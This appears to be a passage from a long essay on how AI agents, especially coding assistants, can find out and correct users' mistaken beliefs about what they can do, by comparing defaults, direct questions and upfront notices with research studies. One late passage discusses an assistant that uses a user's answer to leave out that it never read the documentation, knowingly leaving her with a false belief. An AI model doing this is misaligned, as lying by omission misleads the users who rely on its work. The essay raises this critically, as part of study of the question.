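When an assumption fails, people repair it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) found that speakers prefer to offer a simple phrase and expand on it only if the listener doesn't accept it, which keeps the joint effort of speaker and listener low. In one of Clark and Marshall's examples, Ann says she ran into Ralph, Bob asks who Ralph is, and she explains that he works in their clinic. It would be tiresome to describe Ralph in full every time in case Bob has forgotten him.

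Repairs also take less effort with practice. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who repeatedly referred to the same figures. They took 54 words and six turns over one reference on the first trial, 11 words by the third and four by the sixth. If an agent forgets each conversation, its user will have to go through the long version again.

People also adjust quickly to a partner's expertise. Isaacs and Clark (1987) had pairs arrange pictures of New York landmarks, and found that people who knew the city and people who didn't adapted to each other within a few turns. In a 1999 review, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson described how people often wrongly assume that others know what they themselves know. The designer of a coding assistant that can't browse may therefore overestimate how many users know that it can't. Rich similarly worried about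 leaving a system permanently stuck with its designer's prejudices, although she thought even those would probably be better than nothing.

The comparison with human conversation gives less reason to trust repair when the listener has a false belief. Conversational repair works well when a listener lacks a piece of knowledge. Bob asks who Ralph is because he notices that he can't place the name, but a programmer who wrongly believes that the assistant has read her page doesn't notice anything missing.

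### How much new users differ

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 chatbot users in China about how chatbot memory works. The interviews centred on ChatGPT, which saves information from a user's conversations and uses it in later ones.

The researchers found four understandings of how memory worked. Some participants thought memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data, which worried one of them. A third group, often people with some technical background, pictured the system processing what they typed, for example by summarising it and picking out points to store. Several admitted they didn't know how memory worked, and one wasn't sure it existed.

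These differences affect what an assistant should do. A programmer who thinks memory ends with the conversation will describe her project again every week. One who thinks the assistant stores a summary may leave out the details, and one who thinks her code will become training data may not want to paste it in. Someone who knows she doesn't know what happens to her conversations may simply ask.

Knowing a user's background wouldn't be enough to tell an assistant what that user expects, either. Zhang and colleagues report that uncertainty persisted whatever a participant's technical background or frequency of use. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used the memory function. An assistant that relied on a stereotype of AI researchers would probably have guessed wrong about this person.

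The study can't show how common each understanding is. It had only 18 participants, all aged 19 to 27, and one of them appears in both the third and fourth of its four categories. An interview may also lead people to form theories they had never needed before. But all the participants already used chatbots, and complete newcomers could easily vary more in their understanding.

*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, a larger study published in July 2026, tested how much an agent can guess from a request alone. Six language models read users' opening messages and listed what each user would look for in the answer. The researchers compared these lists with what users asked for or complained about in follow-up messages. The strongest model anticipated only about 40% of the expectations revealed in those follow-ups. The models did better on organisation and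 presentation than on practical usefulness or keeping to the user's constraints.

These expectations were about a response, and they overlap with wishes. A user who writes "shorter, please" wanted a short answer but may never have believed she would get one. The benchmark also includes only conversations in which the user followed up with a clear demand, so it leaves out users who were happy with the first answer and probably makes defaults look worse than they are. The models tested were GPT-4o and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and current ones might do better. The result does show that an opening request reveals only part of what a dissatisfied user wanted, which is a reason to be cautious about guessing her beliefs from it.

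### When the average describes nobody

A default can match what users expect on average and still be wrong about every user. Suppose a programmer's project has ten details that matter, and the assistant carries five of them over to the next conversation. If half of new users expect it to carry over none and half expect all ten, the average expectation is exactly right, but every user is off by five.

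An assistant that acted on this average would see no mismatch and say nothing. The first half of its users would retype five details it already had. The second half would leave out five it had lost and have to fix the script afterwards. If it takes one minute to retype a detail and four minutes to fix the effects of a missing one, each user in the first half loses 5 minutes and each user in the second loses 20, an average of 12.5.

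The mistake here is to average what people believe. The calculation in the previous section averages the losses that follow from each belief, so it would reveal the problem. It would also show that a better default is to briefly ask everyone to repeat all ten details. The second group would waste only the five minutes it takes to retype what the assistant had kept, and the first group would have repeated the details anyway. The average loss would fall to 5 minutes, because this default guards against the mistake that wastes more time.

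So opposed beliefs don't rule out the default policy, but they limit what it can achieve. Every user in this example still loses five minutes, and a single instruction to repeat everything can't recover that time.

Grundy could lose this information when stereotypes conflicted, because it stored an average and lowered its confidence. A middling value with low confidence could mean that Grundy had almost no evidence about a reader, or strong evidence pointing in opposite directions. A coding assistant should store the share of users who hold each belief, because it can't work out from an average which mistakes to prepare for.

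### Defaults learned from experienced users

A default can also describe the wrong people. Rich intended Grundy's stereotype of men to describe adult American men in general, and it began with a strong liking for fast-moving, suspenseful books. The men who used Grundy were mostly intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels and classics, and the stereotype's values for fast pace and suspense both fell considerably during the test.

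An AI agent is more likely to err by learning from long-time users, because they produce most of the data. For example, its logs might cover 100 newcomers, who have had one conversation each, and 100 regular users, who have had 20 each. If 40% of the newcomers and 5% of the regulars think the agent can open links, and we generously assume that the logs reveal this every time, the mistake appears in 140 of 2,100 conversations, or 6.7%.

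Based on the earlier figures, that is just low enough for the assistant to say nothing to anyone. But newcomers lose an average of 8 minutes each when the assistant says nothing, and would lose only 3.4 if it asked them. Newcomers who gave up after a bad first experience make the problem worse, because each leaves a record of only one conversation, however many they might have had.

A design that suits experienced users can also hinder newcomers. In her 1983 article, Rich contrasted a study of expert text editing, which favoured as few keystrokes as possible, with a study of beginners, which favoured commands in full English words. A coding assistant could face the same conflict when repairing a mistake. A regular user may need only the words "no browsing", which tell a newcomer very little.

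Newcomers may also react differently when something goes wrong. Ammari and colleagues cite research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), who found that people with a computing background or long experience of language models treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices tended to see it as something the model had done of its own accord and found it unsettling. Ammari and colleagues couldn't check this in their logs, which didn't record students' previous experience. If it holds more widely, a designer who uses regular users to measure how hard it is to recover from a mistake will underestimate the difficulty for new ones.

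Designers can partly remedy the problem by basing a system's first guess on facts about its new users as well as its users overall, as Rich recommended. For the coding assistant, this means estimating $p$ from recent first conversations and counting each person once. In the example above, this would raise the estimate from 6.7% to 40%, and the assistant would start asking.

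## The case for asking the user directly

A designer may learn from first conversations that 40% of newcomers think the coding assistant can open links, but not whether a particular programmer who has just pasted a link thinks so. She knows what she expected when she pasted it, so the assistant can ask her.

The assistant may take a long time to learn the same thing from her behaviour. Suppose it starts from the earlier figure of 20% and looks for signs that are twice as common among mistaken users as among the rest. It would need seven independent signs to be 95% sure that she was mistaken. If each task with a link produces one sign and she has one such task a week, that takes seven weeks. If she is asked and answers truthfully, the assistant learns this in one exchange and can use the answer whenever she sends another link. A question that takes her one minute adds an average of six seconds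 per task over ten such tasks.

Instructions can also mislead an agent when they rest on a false belief about it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches. Any reward function that looks right to her will send the agent to the unsafe state, so the agent can't learn what she wants by inferring which reward she meant. Her mistake about the switches doesn't change the outcome she expects, so the agent can ask about that instead. Similarly, a programmer who wrongly thinks an assistant can run code may tell it to keep going until the tests pass. The assistant can't follow that instruction, but it can ask what she expects to have at the end.

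Users can also mention beliefs that no designer has thought of. A default covers only the mistakes that earlier users have revealed. If the programmer thinks the assistant kept a copy of the page when a colleague sent the same link last week, the assistant will probably find out only if she tells it.

### Questions as small planning problems

*Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) presents a systematic way for a robot to choose its questions. The robot starts with a description of what the person might believe, in which some conditions are certain and others are in doubt. Each doubtful condition is either part of the person's model or not, so $n$ of them give $2^n$ candidate models, or 1,024 when $n$ is ten.

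One example is the Fetch, a robot that may topple if it drives with its arm out or its torso raised. A worker is used to an older robot that could drive in any posture. She may believe that the Fetch has to tuck in its arm before driving, that it has to lower its torso, both or neither, and the Fetch doesn't know which.

Analysing every candidate model would take too long when many conditions are in doubt, so the method works with the two extremes. The most constrained model includes every requirement the user might believe in and leaves out every helpful effect that is in doubt. The most relaxed model leaves out the doubtful requirements and includes the doubtful helpful effects. A plan that works in the most constrained model works in all the candidates, and a plan that fails in the most relaxed model fails in all of them. Whatever the user believes, the cost of her best plan lies between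 the costs of the best plans in these two models.

A question consists of a starting situation and a goal. To learn about the arm rule, the robot describes a Fetch in room A with its torso already low and asks how it should get to room B. Because the torso is already low, the other rule can't affect her answer. If she says "drive", she doesn't believe in the arm rule, and the robot can discard the two candidates that include it. If she says "tuck the arm, then drive", the robot discards the other two. It then asks about a Fetch with its arm tucked and its torso raised, and her answer leaves one candidate.

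The robot can propose "just drive" and ask the user whether that would work, so she only has to answer yes or no instead of producing a plan herself. Asking whether the Fetch can reach room B at all is less useful, because anyone who knows that the robot can tuck its arm will say yes, whether or not she thinks it needs to tuck it.

A full plan can sometimes test two rules at once. For a Fetch robot that starts with its arm out and its torso raised, the paper lists four possible answers, one per candidate. But in the paper's description of the robot, tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so "tuck, then drive" is as short as any plan for someone who believes in the arm rule, the torso rule or both. That answer therefore eliminates only one of the four candidates. Grover and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that if one action meets two requirements, the robot can't tell which of them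 the person had in mind.

The coding assistant could likewise ask the programmer what she would need to do with a script written from a link before relying on it. If she says "nothing", she probably thinks the assistant both reads the page and runs the code. "Run it" suggests she thinks it only reads the page, and "compare it with the page" suggests she thinks it only runs the code. If she mentions both steps, she probably thinks it does neither. Each belief corresponds to a different step, so one answer can distinguish all four combinations, unless she is someone who checks everything anyway.

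Grover and colleagues tested the method on four standard problems from planning research, including stacking blocks and operating a rover. No people took part, and the standard version of each problem stood in for the person's model. The researchers made between four and ten conditions uncertain and counted the questions needed to identify the right model. The method needed an average of 3.7 or 3.8 questions with four uncertain conditions, depending on the problem, and 9.3 or 9.4 with ten. About half were yes-or-no questions about a proposed plan, which was more than the researchers had expected.

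That is hardly better than asking about each condition in turn. If all 1,024 candidates were equally likely, yes-or-no answers alone couldn't do better, because each answer can at best halve the number that remain, and it takes ten halvings to reach one. The small saving came from questions that tested several conditions together.

Nine questions are too many for most new users, but the assistant can leave out any whose answer wouldn't change what it does next. Grover and colleagues say future versions should choose questions by their value of information. Good defaults would shorten the list further, because the assistant could skip any question whose answer it can already predict with confidence.

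The method also assumes that the person's real model is among the candidates and that she always suggests the optimal plan under that model. A cautious worker might suggest tucking the arm even if she doesn't think the robot has to, and the robot would wrongly infer that she does. A test with simulated people who always plan perfectly can't show how often this would happen.

### Dialogues that start without a model of the user

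An agent can also present its plan first and learn about the user from her objections. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, built a dialogue of this kind for a robot that doesn't know the person's model. She can accept the robot's proposal, point out that part of the explanation is redundant, say why she thinks the plan won't work, or offer a shorter plan. Unless she accepts, the robot revises its explanation and tries again, starting with the shortest explanations.

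In one example, block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot proposes four steps: lift A off B, put A down, pick up B, and stack it on A. The person replies that the robot only needs to stack B on A. The robot infers that she doesn't know it has to be holding B first, and tells her so. She then suggests picking up B and stacking it. The robot explains that it can't pick up a block with another on top, and she agrees to the original plan.

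She still falsely believes that the robot can unstack one block from another even if the first isn't resting on the second. The belief makes no difference to the plan they have just agreed on, so the robot doesn't discover it. In a later problem with three blocks, it leads her to propose a plan that can't work, and the robot corrects the belief then.

This saves time, because the robot ignores beliefs that don't affect the task. But agreement on a plan is then weak evidence that the user understands the agent. If the programmer readily pastes in the text of the page, the assistant has learned nothing about whether she thinks it will run the script.

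Ho and Tran tested the dialogue on 12 planning problems, altering the person's model in six ways for each. The two sides took one to seven rounds to agree, and the resulting explanations matched those of earlier programs that knew the person's model from the start. More corrections didn't necessarily mean more rounds. In one rover problem the robot made 41 corrections in three rounds, while one blocks problem took seven rounds for 11 corrections. The "person" was again a program that could absorb any number of corrections at once. A human who received 41 corrections in three messages might agree just to end the exchange.

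The method also requires both sides to be truthful, to understand each other perfectly and to use the same terms. Shared terms are a common requirement. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a framework for robots that people guide one action at a time, assumes that the robot's internal labels make sense in English, such as "green mug" rather than "object blob". A language model has the vocabulary, but it can still choose words that a new user doesn't understand. A newcomer may make little sense of "Did you know that I have no browsing tool?" but would easily understand "Did you think I had read that page?"

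In both these methods, a person either holds a belief or doesn't. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, allow her to be unsure. Their agent starts by giving every candidate model of her the same probability, then updates these probabilities as they exchange arguments. After each argument the agent makes, she says how much she trusts that argument. When she makes her own argument, the agent takes into account how certain she is.

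In the paper's worked example, four candidates start at 25% each. The agent makes an argument that fits only the first, and the person gives it a trust rating of 0.6. The method converts this rating to a probability of 0.62, using a formula for how people tend to misjudge probabilities, so the first candidate rises to 62% and the other three share the remaining 38%. The person then makes a counterargument, with 90% certainty, that fits only the third and fourth candidates. Those two rise to 45% each, and the first falls to about 8%.

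This rule relies heavily on the person's word. After each statement, it assigns the matching candidates exactly the probability she stated, however likely they were before. A coding assistant using it would set aside everything it had learned about other newcomers as soon as the programmer answered. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes people's stated trust and certainty are accurate.

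Unlike the two planning studies, this one tested its method on people. The researchers recruited 150 participants and kept the data from 143. An AI assistant argued with each participant for up to three rounds about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each round, participants rated their trust in the assistant's argument, picked one of five prepared counterarguments, and ranked four views of the venue from most to least likely. The researchers compared this ranking with the one their method had inferred.

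The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.75 in 55% of cases, compared with 46% to 50% for simpler versions of the method. Without ties, a correlation that high between rankings of four items means that they are identical or differ only by a swap of two neighbours, which random guessing would achieve one time in six. The agent therefore did much better than chance, but even after asking people directly about their views, it was off by more than one such swap in nearly half the cases. Those views were about a venue, and someone's idea of an AI agent could be easier or harder to work out.

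Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, extended the dialogue to five rounds and adjusted the conversion formula to how each person expresses confidence. On data from 184 people, the new version outperformed earlier methods based on argumentation. It too starts by treating all candidates as equally likely, but a coding assistant could start from its default instead.

### What a question tells the user

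Questions also inform the person who answers them. If the assistant asks the programmer which version of the library the page describes, she may realise that it hasn't read the page. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using such exchanges deliberately, with the language model keeping track of what a user understands so that it can help her understand the model better.

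In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) studied how a robot can choose questions that keep people informed. Their robot arm learns how to put away dishes by showing a person two ways of doing it and asking which she prefers. Suppose it has learned that she wants the dishes stacked, but not how high above the table to carry them.

The most informative question for the robot compares a low path that ends with the dishes stacked with a high path that doesn't stack them. The user's choice gives the robot clear evidence about height, but she may conclude that it still doesn't know about stacking. The question that best shows her what the robot has and hasn't learned compares two paths that both stack the dishes but rise and fall along the way. But if both paths have the same average height, her choice gives the robot no new information.

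As a compromise, the robot can ask the user to compare two paths that both end in a stack, one that stays low and one that starts high and comes down later. The robot learns something about the height she prefers, and she can see that it has already learned about stacking.

To find revealing questions, the robot needs a model of how people interpret them. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the options in a question to resemble what the robot has learned. The average of the options suggests what it thinks is right, and the spread between them suggests how unsure it is. The most revealing question is the one after which the person would give the highest probability to what the robot has actually learned. The robot gives each possible question the score

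$$\text{information gained about her preferences} + \lambda \times \text{probability she gives to what it has learned}$$

and asks the one with the highest total. The designer chooses $\lambda$. At zero, the robot cares only about learning from her, and at very high values only about showing her what it knows. As it becomes surer of her preferences, there is less information left to gain, so its questions gradually turn into demonstrations.

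In simulations, people found out no more about the robot's learning from purely informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned roughly as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones. Questions designed both to inform the robot and to show people what it was learning did well on both measures.

The researchers also tested how real people interpret the questions. In an online study, 50 participants watched a robot ask revealing questions about three preferences and, on average, correctly judged which ones it was still unsure about. In a laboratory study, ten people taught a robot three tasks by answering eight questions per task. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing than purely informative ones, and saw no significant difference in how well the robot learned what they wanted.

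Another ten people taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop as soon as they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six of the combined questions, but with purely informative questions they never became confident enough to stop and answered all twelve. In a second task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants noticed this when the robot asked combined questions, but when it asked purely informative ones, they were unsure whether it had learned each preference, including the two it had learned.

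Although the sample was only ten people, halving the number of questions is a large effect. The result also weakens the objection that asking wastes the user's time, since she can stop sooner if she can tell from the questions what the agent already knows.

Those questions were about preferences, but a question about the agent itself can give away the answer. If the assistant asks, "I can't open links, so had you expected me to read that page?", it corrects the programmer before she answers. Her reply will then depend on how well she remembers what she thought a moment ago and whether she wants to admit it. A neutral question avoids this problem, but if she is mistaken, the assistant still has to correct her.

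If the assistant only needs to get this script right, the correction may be enough, because her earlier belief no longer affects the task. But that belief still matters if it suggests she has other mistaken ones. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the same 20% of users are wrong about links, running code and memory. A neutral question about links will identify them, and the assistant can then correct all three mistakes. A question that gives away the answer may correct the mistake about links without revealing the other two.

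### Three ways to word the link question

Users can be wrong about links in more than one way. The assistant can't open them, and one programmer knows this. Another thinks it can if she turns on browsing, which she hasn't done. A third thinks it reads every link it receives. The second and third are both mistaken, but only the third will think the assistant checked this script against the linked page.

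The table gives the replies that each might make to an open question, a yes-or-no question and a choice between two predicted behaviours.

| Question | Knows it can't open links | Thinks browsing is switched off | Thinks it reads every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were you expecting me to do with the link? | See which library I mean | See which library I mean | Follow it |
| Did you think I was able to open links? | No | Yes | Yes |
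| Were you expecting code based on the page itself, or on what I already know about the library? | What you already know | What you already know | The page |

Only the open question invites a belief nobody anticipated, such as that the assistant has kept a colleague's copy of the page. It also gives the user the fewest hints. But the answer can be hard to interpret. "Follow it" might mean she expects the assistant to read the page, or she wants it to use the method described there and is ready to paste in the details. The assistant may need a second question to find out which. It also won't find out that one of the first two programmers is looking forward to a browsing switch that doesn't exist, because both give the same answer.

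Open-ended questions need not burden users. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), language models asked people free-form questions about their preferences. This was sometimes more accurate than the alternatives tested, such as having people write their own prompts, and took less effort. It is less clear whether the same is true of questions about an agent. Free-form answers are also hard to combine, which matters to a designer who wants to use them to improve a default. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a research workshop that includes an exercise to elicit people's mental models of a coding agent, still lists as an open question whether such results can be compared even within a single study.

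The yes-or-no question is the quickest to answer, and its answers are the easiest to count. They reveal everyone who is wrong about what the assistant can do, including the programmer who thinks browsing is merely switched off. But they don't distinguish her from the programmer who will rely on unchecked code, because the question is about what the assistant can do, not what it will do unasked. The question also covers only one belief, and its wording strongly suggests the right answer.

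Choosing between two behaviours requires the programmer to make a prediction, much as the robot's planning problems did. The question identifies a programmer who is about to rely on unchecked code, without asking her about abilities that don't affect this script. It hints at the answer less than the yes-or-no question does, because neither option is obviously right. But offering "the page itself" as an option may lead someone who knew the assistant couldn't read the page to think it can. The two options also leave out a programmer who expected the assistant to ask her for the text, and she may pick one just to get on with her work. A third option, "something else", would let her say that she expected neither.

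For a single script, asking the user to choose between behaviours is the best of the three, because it identifies the user who would otherwise be harmed. It works only if the designer already knows which behaviours people expect. A designer who doesn't could first ask a few dozen newcomers the open question and write the options from their answers.

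## The case for telling every new user the same thing

If a programmer wrongly expects the assistant to open links, the assistant has to tell her that it can't, however it words its question. It could have told every user this at the start. If one short statement corrects every wrong belief that users are likely to hold, the assistant never needs to find out who holds which.

Telling every new user the same thing removes the risk of misjudging what a particular user expects. A user with a mistaken expectation gets the notice even if nothing she writes reveals the mistake.

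Users who expect too little benefit most from a standard message. A programmer who wrongly thinks the assistant can't explain error messages will never paste one in. Nothing goes wrong that the assistant could repair, and her messages look like those of someone who understands her errors, so the assistant is unlikely to ask her about it. She will find out if the assistant tells every newcomer, "You can paste in an error message and I'll explain it."

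### One explanation for sixteen possible commanders

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, worked out how a planning program can find such a statement. In their main example, a robot searches a disaster site while a human commander follows from outside with a map that may be out of date. The robot must travel from point P1 to P5 to collect data. It has chosen the best route it can take, but the commander may think there is a better one.

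The robot doesn't know exactly what she believes, but it has narrowed the possible differences down to four points:

- whether the path from P1 to P9 is open
- whether the path from P4 to P5 is open
- whether the robot can use its hands
- whether it needs them to clear rubble

She may be right or wrong about each, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible models. The robot could ask questions until it knows which model is hers, or it could look for a single explanation, called a *conformant explanation*, that makes its plan the best one in all sixteen.

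Here, three statements are enough. The robot tells her that it can't use its hands, that clearing rubble requires hands, and that the path from P1 to P9 isn't clear. The commander already knew that clearing rubble requires hands. The robot includes the point because she might not have known. (The paper's description of the scenario also has her believing that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable, in which case she didn't need to hear that either.)

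To find this explanation, the robot only has to check the most constrained and most relaxed models, as in Grover and colleagues' method. Its plan has to work in the most constrained model, and no other plan can be better in the most relaxed one. The robot tries the shortest explanations first and stops when its plan passes both tests. With sixteen models this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for working out a separate explanation for each. An explanation of this kind always exists, because in the worst case the robot can list every difference between its model and what she might believe.

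An explanation can also work for most people without working for all. Sreedharan and colleagues define its *robustness* as the total probability of the models in which it succeeds. If $M_1, \dots, M_n$ are the models the person might hold, and $M_i + E$ is what model $M_i$ becomes after she hears explanation $E$, then

$$R(E) = \sum_{i \,:\, C(\pi,\, M_i + E) \,=\, C^*_{M_i + E}} P(M_i).$$

The sum covers only the models in which plan $\pi$ is optimal once the user has heard the explanation. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1.

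The same measure applies to a notice from the coding assistant. Suppose, as before, that 20% of new users are wrong about links, 20% about running code and 20% about memory, independently of one another. If the assistant says nothing, 51% of users are right about all three. A notice about links raises this to 64%, adding a sentence about running code raises it to 80%, and a third sentence about memory raises it to 100%. Robustness doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does, though. If mistakes about memory are the ones that ruin people's work, a notice with a robustness of 80% could leave out the sentence that would prevent them.

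The method also works when the robot knows what people believe but has to address several of them at once. The researchers treat any point on which the listeners differ as uncertain. In a second demonstration, the robot has to explain its route to the commander and to a colleague inside the building. Both wrongly think that one path is open and another closed, and the colleague is also wrong about a third. The robot makes three statements to both, although the commander needs only two. A designer writing a notice for thousands of newcomers faces much the same problem.

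### What asking first would have saved

The alternative is a *conditional explanation*, in which the robot turns its statements about uncertain points into questions. It asks the commander whether she thinks clearing rubble requires hands, and explains only if she says no.

A lucky answer can end the conversation early. For example, the robot asks the user whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she says yes, the robot's plan is the best in every model she might still hold, so it has nothing left to explain. If she says no, it has to give the full explanation. To decide whether a question is worth asking, the robot adds the cost of the better outcome to $\gamma$ times the cost of the worse one. Both outcomes count fully at $\gamma = 1$, and only the better one counts at $\gamma = 0$; the researchers used 0.4.

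They compared the two approaches on 15 problems, five each from three standard planning domains. No people took part. For each problem, the researchers deleted five random facts to create a simulated person's model, then marked some facts as uncertain, so that the robot didn't know whether the person believed them. They treated all the uncertain conditions as equally likely, and the simulated person's model supplied the answers to the robot's questions. Adding up their results for each domain gives these totals:

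| Domain | Statements if the robot only tells | Statements if it asks first | Questions if it asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| Logistics | 24 | 23 | 13 |
| Operating a rover | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 56 | 49 | 25 |

By the planner's count, asking 25 questions saved seven statements. If a question takes the person as much effort as a statement, asking first takes as much effort as 74 statements, while telling takes as much as 56. Applying the earlier threshold between asking and telling to these figures, asking first would save effort only if a question took less than 28% as much effort as a statement.

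Even that may overstate the saving. In two of the rover problems, the conditional explanation included no questions and still used one statement fewer than the conformant one. But an explanation that works without questions is itself conformant, so the search for conformant explanations should have found it too. Without those two problems, the conditional explanations saved five statements in total and required 25 questions.

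Questions saved so few statements because the simulated person was usually wrong about the uncertain points, so the robot had to make the statement anyway after roughly three-quarters of its questions. If she had been wrong only a fifth of the time, as in the link example, 25 questions would have saved 20 statements, and asking would have been worthwhile even if a question were nearly 80% as burdensome as a statement. How often real users are wrong about an agent depends on the agent and the belief, and deleting facts at random can't provide an estimate.

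The count also treats all statements as equally burdensome. A person can skim a sentence she already agrees with, but she has to stop and answer a question. But the simulated person never tired of hearing things she knew. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a real person might find the repetition annoying and trust the robot less. They suggest having the planner favour statements about her known misconceptions, though these aren't always enough to justify the plan.

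The researchers also worry that a robot that asks what someone believes in order to say less is exploiting gaps in that person's knowledge, which could amount to lying by omission. Suppose the coding assistant asks the programmer whether she is going to check the script against the documentation. She says yes, so it doesn't mention that it never read the documentation. The script will probably be fine, but the assistant has knowingly left her with a false belief.

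A conformant explanation can do this too, because it leaves out whatever doesn't affect how the plan looks, as the Fetch's shortest explanation does. A general notice can do better only by describing the agent's limits whether or not they affect the current task.

### Telling people before they need to know

The strongest demand for early disclosure comes from people who learned of a chatbot's limits at a bad moment. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about chatbots that refuse to discuss certain subjects with users seeking mental health support. One user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot wouldn't help during an online conflict. Another, who had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, felt angry and sad when it declined to continue a conversation. The default policy relies on correcting such expectations after they fail, which in these cases means while the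 user is already upset.

Both the users and the mental health professionals in the study wanted chatbots to explain their limits before anyone confided in them. One user wanted everyone to have to go through a brief explanation. The professionals wanted something more substantial than a generic disclaimer. One said she tells all her patients that she has to act to keep them safe if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. She doesn't first find out which patients already know this. If she did, and wrongly assumed that a patient knew, that patient could be badly hurt by the discovery.

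Another professional suggested a label like the one on medicine, listing signs that the chatbot was starting to do harm. But one user, complaining about the standard advice to see a doctor, gave the warning on a headache remedy as an example of advice that almost nobody follows. People may want a notice even if they never act on it. The researchers had also shown the interviewees six design recommendations, which may have prompted some of the enthusiasm for disclosure.

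### Whether advance notices work

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways to set users' expectations of a program that highlighted meeting requests in emails. The program was right half the time, but people in a pretest had expected it to be right about 75% of the time. The first design was a gauge showing 50% accuracy, the second gave four example sentences with the program's verdict on each, and the third was a slider that let users choose between more missed meetings and more false alarms.

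Participants who saw the gauge expected an accuracy of about 68% on average, compared with 79% among those who saw only the other designs. The gauge helped, but people still expected far too much even though it plainly showed the true figure.

In a second experiment, participants handled 20 emails with the help of a version of the program that either mostly missed meetings or mostly raised false alarms. Users of the version that missed meetings rated it 5.23 out of 7 for acceptance if they had seen one of the designs first, and 4.56 if they hadn't. The designs made no significant difference to acceptance of the other version, which had disappointed people less. Nor did they significantly affect how accurately or quickly people did the task. So the designs made the more disappointing version easier to accept, but there is no sign that they reduced the kind of loss that $L$ measures.

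In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied whether an introduction helps people trust a system about as much as it deserves. They had 418 people in the UK judge 15 predictions by a program that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer. Some received an introduction without examples, and others saw examples of high-confidence predictions, low-confidence ones or both. One group also learned that small changes such as rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result.

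Only the warning about altered photographs had a reliable effect, and only compared with the introduction that had no examples. It affected some measures of how people rated individual predictions, but not their general trust in the system. The particular set of 15 predictions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the program's actual performance. The introductions explained only about another 3%.

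That comparison understates the effect of the notices, because the program's actual performance also differed between the sets of predictions. Even if everyone had given identical ratings, some ratings would have been less accurate than others. The set of predictions explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions explained a further 5.4%, both small effects. Experience was no substitute for a good notice, since people's trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

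The results are worse for the general warnings that most chatbots carry. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three cases, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that favoured the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it made no difference to how they used the advice. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so following the advice wasn't clearly wrong. The students presumably also knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so the warning had no false belief to correct.

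Telling users where a system tends to fail looks more promising than giving them a general warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice a chatbot's errors, and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In a 400-person experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, three measures, including a standing disclaimer, sometimes made people rely less on bad advice but generally didn't make them better at telling it from good advice. By contrast, Cabrera, Perer and Hong found that people caught more errors when they were told where the system tended to fail.

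"I can't open links" is even more specific. It names one ability that the assistant either has or lacks, and the user doesn't have to judge when the notice applies. The closest evidence in the review is that people acted differently when a system explicitly stated that it had no data behind an answer. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that an organisation's chatbot would volunteer such a statement, but a coding assistant with no browsing tool can easily do so. The experiments on accuracy and trust therefore aren't strong evidence against a notice about links, though they are a reason for caution about notices such as "my code is sometimes wrong".

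### Notices that go unread

A notice can't correct the expectations of users who ignore it. In Kocielnik and colleagues' second experiment, people looked at the designs for about 15 seconds on average. In the first experiment, 23% of participants couldn't correctly say what they had seen on the previous page, and in the second, 19% failed the attention checks. The researchers excluded these people, so the benefits they report are for those who were paying attention. All the participants were also paid to take part, and a real user who is trying to finish a script has less reason to read an introduction.

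This can change which policy is best. In the earlier example with $t = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, acting on the default cost 4 minutes per user, telling everyone cost 1, and asking first cost 1.2. If a share $s$ of users skip the notice, they save the minute of reading but lose what they would have lost under the default. The average cost of telling everyone becomes

$$(1-s) \times 1 + s \times 4 = 1 + 3s.$$

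At $s = 0.23$ that is 1.69. Telling everyone is still much better than saying nothing, but asking is better than telling if more than about 7% of users skip the notice. This assumes that users answer the question and that mistaken users read the reply, which is plausible if the assistant waits for an answer before continuing.

Instead of putting the notice on a welcome screen, the assistant can tell every user the same thing the first time she pastes a link: "I can't open links, so this script is based on what I already know about the library." It still doesn't need to know what she believes. She reads the notice when it affects her work, and people who never paste a link don't see it. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI systems whose quality they can't see, recommends this kind of placement, next to the decision rather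 than in separate documentation.

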